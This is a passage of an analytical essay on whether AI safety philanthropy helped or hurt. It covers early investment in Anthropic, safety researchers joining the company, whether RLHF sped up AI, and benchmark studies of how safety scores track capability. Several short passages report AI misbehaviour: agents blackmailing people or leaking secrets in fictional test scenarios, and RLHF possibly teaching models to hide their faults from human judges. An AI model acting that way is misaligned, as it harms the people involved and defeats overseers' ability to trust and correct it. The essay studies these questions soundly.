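Some of these sums may overlap, but corporate investors later put in far more than Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. Google's $300 million was more than twice the size of the first round and came less than two years after it. *Amazon, Alphabet profit from Anthropic's IPO* (Liyanage, 2026) reports that Amazon began investing in 2023 and had put in $13 billion by mid-2026, and that Google's parent company had committed up to $40 billion if Anthropic met certain targets. Amazon's investment was 18 times what Anthropic had raised in its first two rounds. *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that the last private round valued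 Anthropic at $965 billion. Fortune (2026) estimates that Amazon then owned between 14% and 17% of the company.

PitchBook (2026) puts Anthropic's total capital by mid-2026 at $126.8 billion, of which the first two rounds made up slightly more than 0.5%. That share understates their importance, because Amazon and Google invested when Anthropic already had staff, computers and a working model. How much the early investors mattered depends on whether Anthropic would have reached that point without them.

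### Would someone else have paid?

Tallinn answers his critics much as Moskovitz does about OpenAI. He says that well-known AI researchers have no trouble raising money, and that without him venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation. He believes the founders chose investors like him to keep venture capital's profit motive from shaping their early strategy. He thinks such investors may also have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he is not sure.

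One of those critics agreed that by 2021 Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists. OpenAI had struggled to raise money in 2018, but Anthropic's founders had more to show investors, since several of them had worked on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. So Tallinn is probably right about the first $124 million, and his and Moskovitz's money probably brought Anthropic forward by a few months at most.

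The $500 million from FTX would have been much harder to replace. In 2019, Khosla had thought $50 million for OpenAI reckless, and FTX paid ten times as much for shares in a company with no product. If nobody had replaced FTX, Anthropic would have had $204 million instead of $704 million to spend before Google invested about a year later. It wanted the money for large-scale computing, the part of AI research that depends most directly on cash. If early backers who cared about AI safety sped Anthropic up, FTX was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

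Tallinn's argument also limits the credit that investors can claim. If Anthropic would have raised the same money anyway, his investment did little harm, but it also did little good unless it mattered who owned the shares. Tallinn thought it did, and said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". Instead of taking a board seat himself, he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and shared his worries.

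By then Tallinn had concluded that the plan had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had just published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had backed signed it. He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than its rivals, and said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited over safety concerns. But he was not sure that anyone should be building such systems. Moskovitz seems to have had no more success, since he would have had little need to appeal through a newspaper in 2026 if he could have slowed the company down from the inside.

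Tallinn had tried the same approach with DeepMind. He invested early in the London lab, which opened in 2010, and sat on its board. Google bought it in 2014, and a director of a start-up has little influence once one of the world's largest companies owns the business. DeepMind became one of the leading labs and is now the core of Google's AI work. Anthropic's case is slightly different, because its founders set out to build a lab that put safety first and have kept it independent. But in both cases, safety-minded investors put in money early, supplied a small part of the eventual total and gained little lasting control.

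### One investor or a whole community?

Tallinn's counterfactual is about one investor at a time. Suppose ten people could each fund a lab that they all think might be dangerous. Each concludes that investing is harmless because the other nine would fund the lab anyway. The lab gets its money, although it would have got none if all ten had refused.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of its plans, becoming biased in its favour or taking part in something he thought increased the danger. Tallinn has said that Dai's refusal makes the criticism of Tallinn's own policy fair. Tallinn had also hesitated because investing might signal approval, but he still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused.

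The example of the ten investors is weaker if an eleventh has no such worries, and in 2021 many venture capitalists had none. It works better for things that only the AI safety community could supply, such as staff who already understood the field and the reputation that helped to attract them. A critic of Tallinn argued that Anthropic could have lost much of its support if the whole community had treated it as a threat, but acknowledged that the community would also have made enemies of the founders and lost any influence over them.

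When the critic asked Tallinn whether the safety work his money supported had made up for the extra competition, he replied that "sign uncertainty sucks", meaning uncertainty about whether the net effect is good or bad, and that it keeps coming up when his fund decides on grants. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe, partly because he expects safety work to need more money if AI advances quickly. He admits that this works badly if powerful AI comes very soon, because he cannot easily sell shares in private companies in time to give the money away.

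### People who moved

Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. The founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though personal conflict between Amodei and Altman also played a part. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, so the early recruits are a small minority, but ties to effective altruism remain. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco that February, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

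Karnofsky's move attracted the most attention. In January 2025 he joined the technical staff of Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. He worked on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that his marriage gave him a large financial stake in Anthropic wherever he worked. He said that a nonprofit's main advantage is its neutrality, and that nobody would have seen him as neutral if he had worked at one.

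Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led Open Philanthropy's research on how AI might transform the world, followed later that year. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he would help design Claude's character and the principles it should follow. He thought his background suited the work, and after years of writing about frontier labs from a distance, he wanted to see how one operates.

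Carlsmith's post is unusually useful evidence because so much of it counts against his own decision. He believes that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. He writes that nobody in a wiser and better-coordinated world would allow any of them to try.

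He joined anyway because he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that this thought experiment can mislead, because it is easy to forget what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be working for a rival, and others doing safety research at a university or a charity.

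He also thinks the answer doesn't settle where any one person should work, since someone can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. He acknowledged that by joining he was adding to the concentration of safety researchers at one company, which might lead to groupthink or make the community reluctant to criticise Anthropic. He kept his right to shares in the company for the time being. When a reader raised the conflict of interest, he replied that he was weighing it against how much he could donate and his own security and freedom.

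Money may soon flow the other way, from Anthropic's founders to philanthropy. All seven have promised to give away 80% of their shares, though nothing forces them to. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei were together worth about $45.5 billion on the first day of trading. If nearly all of that was Anthropic stock, their pledges alone were worth about $36 billion that day, but the share price has since fallen a long way.

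Such sums could fund a lot of safety work, including at the nonprofits that check Anthropic's claims. Transformer quotes a forum user who expects donors from the AI industry to be reluctant to "bite the hand that feeds them". If they are, groups that want to halt AI development would get little of the money, and groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible would get more.

### What would a ceiling on grants have changed?

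A cap on Open Philanthropy's AI grants would not have stopped either of Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Tallinn's money was his own, FTX was a separate company, and Moskovitz invested outside the grant budget. A cap might have left Moskovitz with more money to invest. AI also made up a much smaller share of Open Philanthropy's spending in 2021 than it does now, so only a very low cap would have mattered then, and one of 30% would probably have cut nothing.

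A strict cap could have left Anthropic with fewer people to hire from. Open Philanthropy has long funded 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity that has recommended that engineers apply to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy has also paid for courses and fellowships that bring people into AI safety, some of whom later joined frontier labs. This is the only way grants clearly helped Anthropic, and nobody has a good estimate of how much. But the same grants trained people for independent research groups, for government and for organisations that now campaign against Anthropic, and a cap would have reduced the supply of those people too.

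If creating Anthropic was a mistake, it therefore resulted more from investments, endorsements and career choices than from the size of a grant budget. A rule against investing in frontier labs would have kept Moskovitz out of Anthropic's first funding round. Advice not to work at such labs might have done more to hinder the company, because engineers with the right experience were harder to replace than the $124 million raised in that round.

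### The case for a careful company at the front

Whether this help did good or harm depends on whether the world is safer with Anthropic in it. In his interview with Wiblin, published in October 2025, Karnofsky argued that it is. He said that a company can do some things to reduce risk only if it has some of the best models.

Above all, it can develop safeguards cheap enough for rivals to adopt. Karnofsky compared this with the cage-free campaigns that Open Philanthropy funded. Campaigners had spent years trying to turn people vegan or get factory farming banned, but a handful of protesters could often get a company to promise to go cage-free, because doing so cost it little. Karnofsky thinks many AI safeguards could spread the same way if somebody first works out how to make them cheap.

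A company that attracts customers and staff by being responsible puts pressure on its rivals to compete on safety, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". It can also publish how its newest models behave in tests and in real use, even if its competitors won't do the same.

There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable policies. They might have done so anyway, since governments were asking for something similar. But a research charity without a frontier model probably could not have set the example, because it would have had nothing to apply such a policy to.

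Karnofsky thinks many leaders of AI companies do not believe in the risks, or do not care about them, so he rejects the idea that the companies all wish they could slow down and race only because the others do. He expects that if Anthropic dropped out, these leaders would be delighted and would pick up its investors and much of its talent. He concedes that AI would then advance more slowly, because fewer people would be working on it. But he expects the slowdown to be slight even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, and he thinks the loss of their influence would matter more.

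Anthropic can point to sacrifices it has made. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list that Amodei wrote in October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. The list includes Anthropic's support for SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular, and safeguards that block help with biological weapons. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, agrees that the items on the list involved substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

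### The case that it sped up the race

Tallinn told Semafor that when he led Anthropic's first funding round, he thought it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but also saw that "this is proliferation". Another strong competitor gives every other lab a reason to move faster, raises the price of computers and researchers, and shows investors that there is money to be made.

Anthropic has become a stronger competitor than many of its early supporters expected. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its overall index, ahead of the best public models from OpenAI and Google. Huamani reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing some of the work. METR's ability to discover and publish this supports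 Karnofsky's point about informing the world, but the critics feared this kind of acceleration.

Anthropic used to describe its aims more modestly. In 2023 it wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and held it back. Many supporters concluded that Anthropic would never push the frontier, though it had not said so. Its emphasis has since changed a great deal. Calvin's list of complaints includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this and some other matters better, but defended the underlying idea. He said experience had taught him that the race to the top works far better when the company running it is at the frontier.

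Calvin also listed deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had earlier promised to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Karnofsky led the drafting of the February 2026 version, which dropped that commitment. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. But if rivals copy Anthropic when it strengthens its policies, they may copy this change too.

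Some former allies have turned against Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, one of Anthropic's own researchers, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei responded by calling for the whole industry to slow down. On the day of the share offering, he promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, though investors who had just paid more than $80 billion for shares may be less willing to wait.

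We can compare the two cases with the same rough arithmetic as the OpenAI grant. Suppose Anthropic's existence has brought the frontier forward by six months, and the chance of an AI catastrophe would otherwise be 10%. If a year less to prepare adds one percentage point to that chance, Anthropic has added half a point. To make up for it, Anthropic's safeguards and example have to remove 5% of the risk across all labs, which seems possible for a company whose policies its rivals copy. If a year less to prepare adds five points, its safeguards and example have to remove 25% of the risk, which is very hard to believe.

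The six-month figure could easily be wrong. The second- and third-ranked models in November 2026, from OpenAI and Google, came out within days of Anthropic's leading model, so removing Anthropic would have delayed the frontier little that month. But OpenAI and Google might not have moved so fast over the previous three years without competition from Anthropic. Karnofsky's view that the slowdown would be slight depends on rivals racing just as hard without Anthropic, and neither he nor his critics can test that.

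Amodei's argument for staying at the front also has no obvious stopping point, because it can justify any improvement in Anthropic's models as a gain in influence over everyone else's. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he would want out if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask whether stopping would persuade anyone else to stop. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race even if no one else does, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

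## Does AI safety research itself speed up AI?

A donor who gives nothing to frontier labs may still help them, because companies can use what safety researchers discover. Hardly anyone in the debate denies this, but people disagree about how much it speeds up AI progress and whether the gain in safety is worth it. Safety research can also backfire in other ways, such as by giving people a false sense of security, as Karnofsky points out in remarks collected in *Quotes*. But the argument for a cap relies mostly on acceleration.

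### How safety work helps capabilities

Safety research can speed up AI most directly by producing techniques that also make better products. A model that reliably does what people ask is less likely to cause harm by accident and easier to sell. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers worried about AI risk developed at OpenAI. The company later used it to build ChatGPT.

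Understanding how models work can also help engineers improve them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, found parts of language models that continue patterns from earlier in the text, and called them induction heads. In 2022 a Stanford-led group used a task based on induction heads to find and fix weaknesses in an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models. The alternative did not replace the transformer, so the work probably had little effect on the most advanced models.

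Tests built for safety research can become targets for AI companies. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Its creators hoped it would help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Companies now cite GPQA scores as evidence of scientific ability when they launch models.

Safety training programmes supply labs with staff. Suppose a programme trains 100 people, ten of whom end up making models more capable, and six of those ten would have done so anyway. The programme has then added four people to the capabilities workforce. Four more people would hardly matter to Anthropic today, but in early 2022 they would have been a tenth of its staff. This harm has to be weighed against the benefit from graduates who took up safety work and would otherwise have done something else. The number of graduates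 who join frontier labs is a poor measure of harm because it includes people on safety teams and people who would have joined anyway.

Publicity about AI risk can attract founders and investors, because a warning that AI could take over the world also advertises its power. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI risk, had got many people interested in building human-level AI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, but Musk did help found OpenAI out of fear of what Google might build. This could be the largest of these effects, but it is also the hardest to blame on grants, because publishing a warning costs little.

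### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This teaches it a great deal, but it doesn't make the model helpful. If someone types a question, the model may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. RLHF turns such a model into an assistant in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
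2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices.
3. The first model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the second step, if the reward model scores two answers r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and three points means 95%. The reward model saves labour, since people can compare thousands of answers but not millions. In the third step, engineers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Otherwise the model being trained tends to produce strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

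The approach appeals for safety because people can often recognise good behaviour, even though nobody can write down a formula for it. Its weakness is that people reward behaviour that looks good to them, which may not actually be good.

### Who built it, and who paid

Christiano (2023) recounts his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered starting with feedback generated by a program, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. The project went better than he expected, and researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published the results together in 2017.

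An early attempt with language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, built a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe led the work of adding it to products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

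Christiano always thought simple RLHF might fail for very capable systems, because their actions would be too hard for people to judge. He wanted to work on more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. He built simple RLHF partly to change their minds.

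Most of this work took place inside OpenAI, so OpenAI's general budget paid for it. Open Philanthropy's unrestricted grant made up 23% of OpenAI's early donations, so some of the grant in effect paid for RLHF. The case is therefore relevant to philanthropy, but it isn't an example of an outside safety group handing its results to industry, because the researchers already worked for the company that profited.

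### Days or months?

Christiano's estimate of the damage is small. In a footnote added long after he published the post, he made a "wild" guess that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. They cover his own part in RLHF and in OpenAI's early language models, but not the work of Irving, Lowe and others. If we attribute 23% of the 4.4 days to Open Philanthropy's grant, its share is about one day.

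He gave two main reasons for keeping the number low. Companies could get nearly the same results using only the first of the three steps, training models to imitate good answers. And as RLHF became more valuable commercially, it became more certain that someone else would develop it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. In his view, ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. He also doubted that others would soon have developed RLHF, because Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built the infrastructure for it, and many of its staff came from OpenAI.

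Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free chatbot that anyone could use, at a time when most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, and that a version of ChatGPT trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they first seemed to. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that estimate. He guessed that such an increase might bring human-level AI forward by a week or two, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated that delay at 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building human-level AI and saw some chance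 that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least 4 to 8 weeks.

There is some evidence on whether RLHF mattered as much to the product as Habryka thought. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, although imitation alone accounted for some of the improvement. Of the two models that came just before ChatGPT, one was trained to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was better by a real but modest amount, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so these comparisons may not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

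Habryka later pointed to the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It was often hostile to users, and an outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka thought this showed that RLHF could determine whether a product was viable. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Another commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's best answers but a lot to prevent its worst ones, and that companies decide whether to release a model largely by how well they can stop it misbehaving. That seems right, and it makes RLHF more commercially important than Christiano allowed. His claim that others would have developed it is better supported, since rival labs adopted it quickly once they saw ChatGPT. It is much less clear whether anyone else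 would have had it ready by November 2022.

Christiano also argued that a delay would have been less useful than it sounds. If people had gone on underestimating AI, investment would have grown more slowly and then jumped when they noticed their mistake. He thinks most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so a slow start followed by a sudden rush gains little. A reader objected that it would be better still if everybody then agreed not to rush, which is true, but nobody could have counted on such an agreement in 2018.

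Two of his concessions damage his case more than anything his critics proved. He thinks the best case for harm is that people worried about safety helped to train large language models, rather than that they worked on RLHF. He also admitted that most of the follow-up research did not work well on models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected methods such as debate to become interesting on models about a hundredth the size they turned out to need. Safety researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime and waited for companies to develop RLHF for their own reasons.

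Later developments make "a few days" look less secure. In 2024, labs began using reinforcement learning at scale to teach models to reason through mathematics and programming problems, checking the answers automatically instead of relying on human judgements. If the teams and software built for RLHF sped up that transition, the acceleration was larger than anyone accounted for in early 2023. But DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to master games years earlier, so labs had another way to develop this training.

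### Do safety tests measure safety?

The dispute is hard to settle partly because researchers often can't tell whether a result makes AI safer or just more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much safety and capability overlap. They took scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, for 26 chatbots and 27 models without chat training. For each group, they used principal component analysis to find the single scale on which the models differed most. Among the chatbots, this scale captured about 71% of the variation in scores, so a chatbot's position on it is a fair summary of its capability.

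They then ranked the same models by each safety test and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and a negative figure means more capable models did worse on safety. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

| Test | What counts as safe | Correlation with capability |
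|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
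| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability. The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of subject. For example, the Brier score is a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It had a correlation of 95.5% with language models' accuracy, because it also includes a term that improves as the model gets more answers right. A calibration measure without that term had a correlation of only 20.1%.

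These figures don't show that safety research made any model more capable. A high correlation mainly suggests that ordinary progress will raise the score anyway, so a grant to raise it may be wasted. The grant does harm if researchers raise the score by building better models and everyone counts this as safety progress. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of this mislabeling, since researchers who want money from safety donors have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work. A donor who gives more without checking more carefully will probably fund more such work.

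Later studies mostly support the finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and analysed the 48 that gave usable results. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with scores on capability tests than with scores on other tests meant to measure the same quality. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse harmless ones, did measure something separate from capability. The overall pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

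Desai and colleagues also found that the way researchers score a test can matter more than its subject. Tests that used an AI model as the judge tended to rank models similarly even when they were meant to measure different things. Some of the correlations in *Safetywashing* may therefore reflect the format of the tests, many of which are multiple-choice.

Tests of what a model chooses to do give different results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10% on the scale above) between safe behaviour and a popular rating of general quality. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Models that knew more completed more ordinary tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But among 21 models, those that knew more were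 also somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour. This weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the group to 40 models, and another striking correlation, found among seven models, disappeared among 18. Results from a few dozen models, including those in *Safetywashing*, therefore call for some caution.

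Together, the studies suggest that tests of knowledge about ethics or truth mostly measure a model's capability, while tests of its behaviour often don't. Grants for work on behaviour are therefore less likely to pay for progress that companies would make anyway. These grants can still accelerate AI, because a company may be more willing to release a model that behaves well.

### Visible and hidden problems

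Wei Dai (2025) generalizes that last point in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai divides safety problems into those that company leaders and politicians can easily see and those they can't. Leaders are unlikely to release a model with an obvious unsolved problem, such as a willingness to help terrorists build biological weapons. If safety researchers solve that problem, the model comes out sooner, leaving less time to work on the problems that leaders haven't noticed.

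Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as it has solved the visible problems. Those will take until 2030 to solve and the hidden ones until 2032, so the world will be exposed to the hidden problems for two years. If a grant helps solve the visible problems by 2029 but doesn't speed up work on the hidden ones, the world will be exposed for three years.

Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may have low or even negative value, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. He reached this view after wondering why he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic, although he had often wished that more philosophers worked on AI safety. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists hidden problems that concern him, including the concentration of power after human-level AI arrives and the risk of AI systems making serious philosophical mistakes.

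The best reply is that visible problems often don't delay AI. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. One commenter doubted that Anthropic would postpone a model because the document describing the model's intended character was mediocre. If Carlsmith had stayed away from Anthropic, the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. In the example above, if the company was going to release its system in 2029 with or without the grant, the grant only reduces the system's faults.

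The same commenter added that a problem is often easiest to solve once it is visible, because researchers can then reproduce it and test solutions. Someone who avoids every problem companies have noticed will spend much of their time on problems that nobody can yet study properly.

Dai responded by restricting the argument to problems that would actually delay a release. That keeps the argument valid, but it then covers much less safety work. Some such problems do exist. Anthropic held back its first version of Claude in 2022 partly over safety concerns, and RLHF addressed the offensive and erratic answers that had embarrassed the makers of earlier chatbots. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, worries less that RLHF sped up releases than that solving the visible problem made hidden ones worse, because a model that learns to please human judges may also learn to hide its faults from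 them.

### When a small speed-up outweighs the benefit

Safety research could do net harm even if, as its defenders often point out, it contributes very little to overall AI progress, because it may contribute even less to safety. Suppose powerful AI is ten years away and a project brings it forward by one day, which is 0.03% of the time remaining. If, as before, losing a year of preparation adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, losing a day adds about 1 in 36,500. A project that also reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 through its safety work then does net harm. If it reduces that chance by 1 in 10,000, it does nearly four times as much good as harm.

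On the same assumption, the 4.4 days in Christiano's estimate added 0.012 percentage points of risk, and Habryka's four to eight weeks for RLHF added 0.08 to 0.15 points. If the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 10%, RLHF had to remove about 0.1% of that risk to break even on the first estimate, and about 0.8% to 1.5% on the second. Either seems achievable for a technique that every later approach to alignment could build on, but the higher figure is harder to reach if, as Christiano admits, the follow-up work started too early.

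Christiano defends safety research in general by comparing a safety researcher's share of the work in each field. Suppose 100,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and the side effects of one safety researcher's work advance capabilities as much as one full-time capabilities researcher does. The safety researcher then supplies 0.1% of all safety work and 0.001% of all capabilities work, so their share of safety work is 100 times larger. Few people in the safety field are trying to advance capabilities, so the real ratio should usually be higher.

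The weak point is the assumption that safety researchers contribute to capabilities only as much as ordinary researchers do. People who took powerful AI seriously early were right about something most of the field had wrong, and they may have seen useful ideas earlier too. If the side effects of one person's work equal the output of 50 capabilities researchers, the ratio falls from 100 to 2. Christiano's guess that he was among the 100 people who accelerated AI most suggests that such people exist, and the average safety researcher's effect on capabilities is a poor estimate of theirs.

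When Christiano was asked to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world, he listed five explanations, roughly from most to least plausible, and put hastening dangerous AI last. He added that for anyone making a serious effort to do good, the chance that the work achieves nothing usually matters far more than the chance that it does harm. He thinks people overestimate how easily they could change the world by accident, given how hard it is to change on purpose. He made an exception for attempts to gain political power or undermine other people's plans, which are more likely to do harm.

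Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing 10 units of good, an 80% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of doing 2 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.8. Removing the risk of harm raises this to 1.0, while doubling the chance of success to 20%, with the chance of doing nothing falling to 70%, raises it to 1.8. A donor with limited time should therefore focus on whether the project will work. But if the possible harm is 10 units instead of 2, the expected value starts at zero and either improvement adds 1 unit. So Christiano's reply works only if accidental harms are usually much smaller than intended benefits, which contradicts step 2 of the argument for a ceiling.

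He is probably right about most safety research. He said that if alignment work were not really helping, he would have more important reasons to stop than its effect on the pace of AI. Similarly, a donor who requires evidence that a project will reduce risk will already reject most projects that do net harm by speeding up AI, because those projects have little or no benefit to offset the harm. The hard cases are projects like RLHF, where the benefit is real and companies want the result as much as safety researchers do.

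## Has AI safety philanthropy done more good than harm so far?

We also have to count what the money achieved. Donors and their supporters claim credit for a research field that barely existed before, independent groups that test frontier models, some of the staff at government AI institutes, and laws and company policies that draw on work the donors funded.

The growth of the field is the easiest of these to confirm. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI and which turned to AI's risks in 2005. A small group of private donors supported the field at first, and Open Philanthropy started making grants in 2015. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100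 in 2025, though one reader thought it had missed dozens of organisations. Grants can't explain all of that growth, because ChatGPT was released in between and drew wide attention to the subject.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Berger gives MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, as an example of a project that grew from a small grant. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students connected with Stanford. The first cohort had five fellows, and there were no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety or security, and they make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some large companies and government institutes.

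That figure doesn't show how many of them would have got there without MATS. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, examined 17 such programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. She noted that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. MATS accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, so it may be measuring how well it picks people instead of how much it helps them.

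In MATS's own survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Only 46% of alumni replied, and "possibly" can mean a small chance. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes a later survey, from 2025, and warns that its 123 respondents were mostly the engaged and successful alumni.

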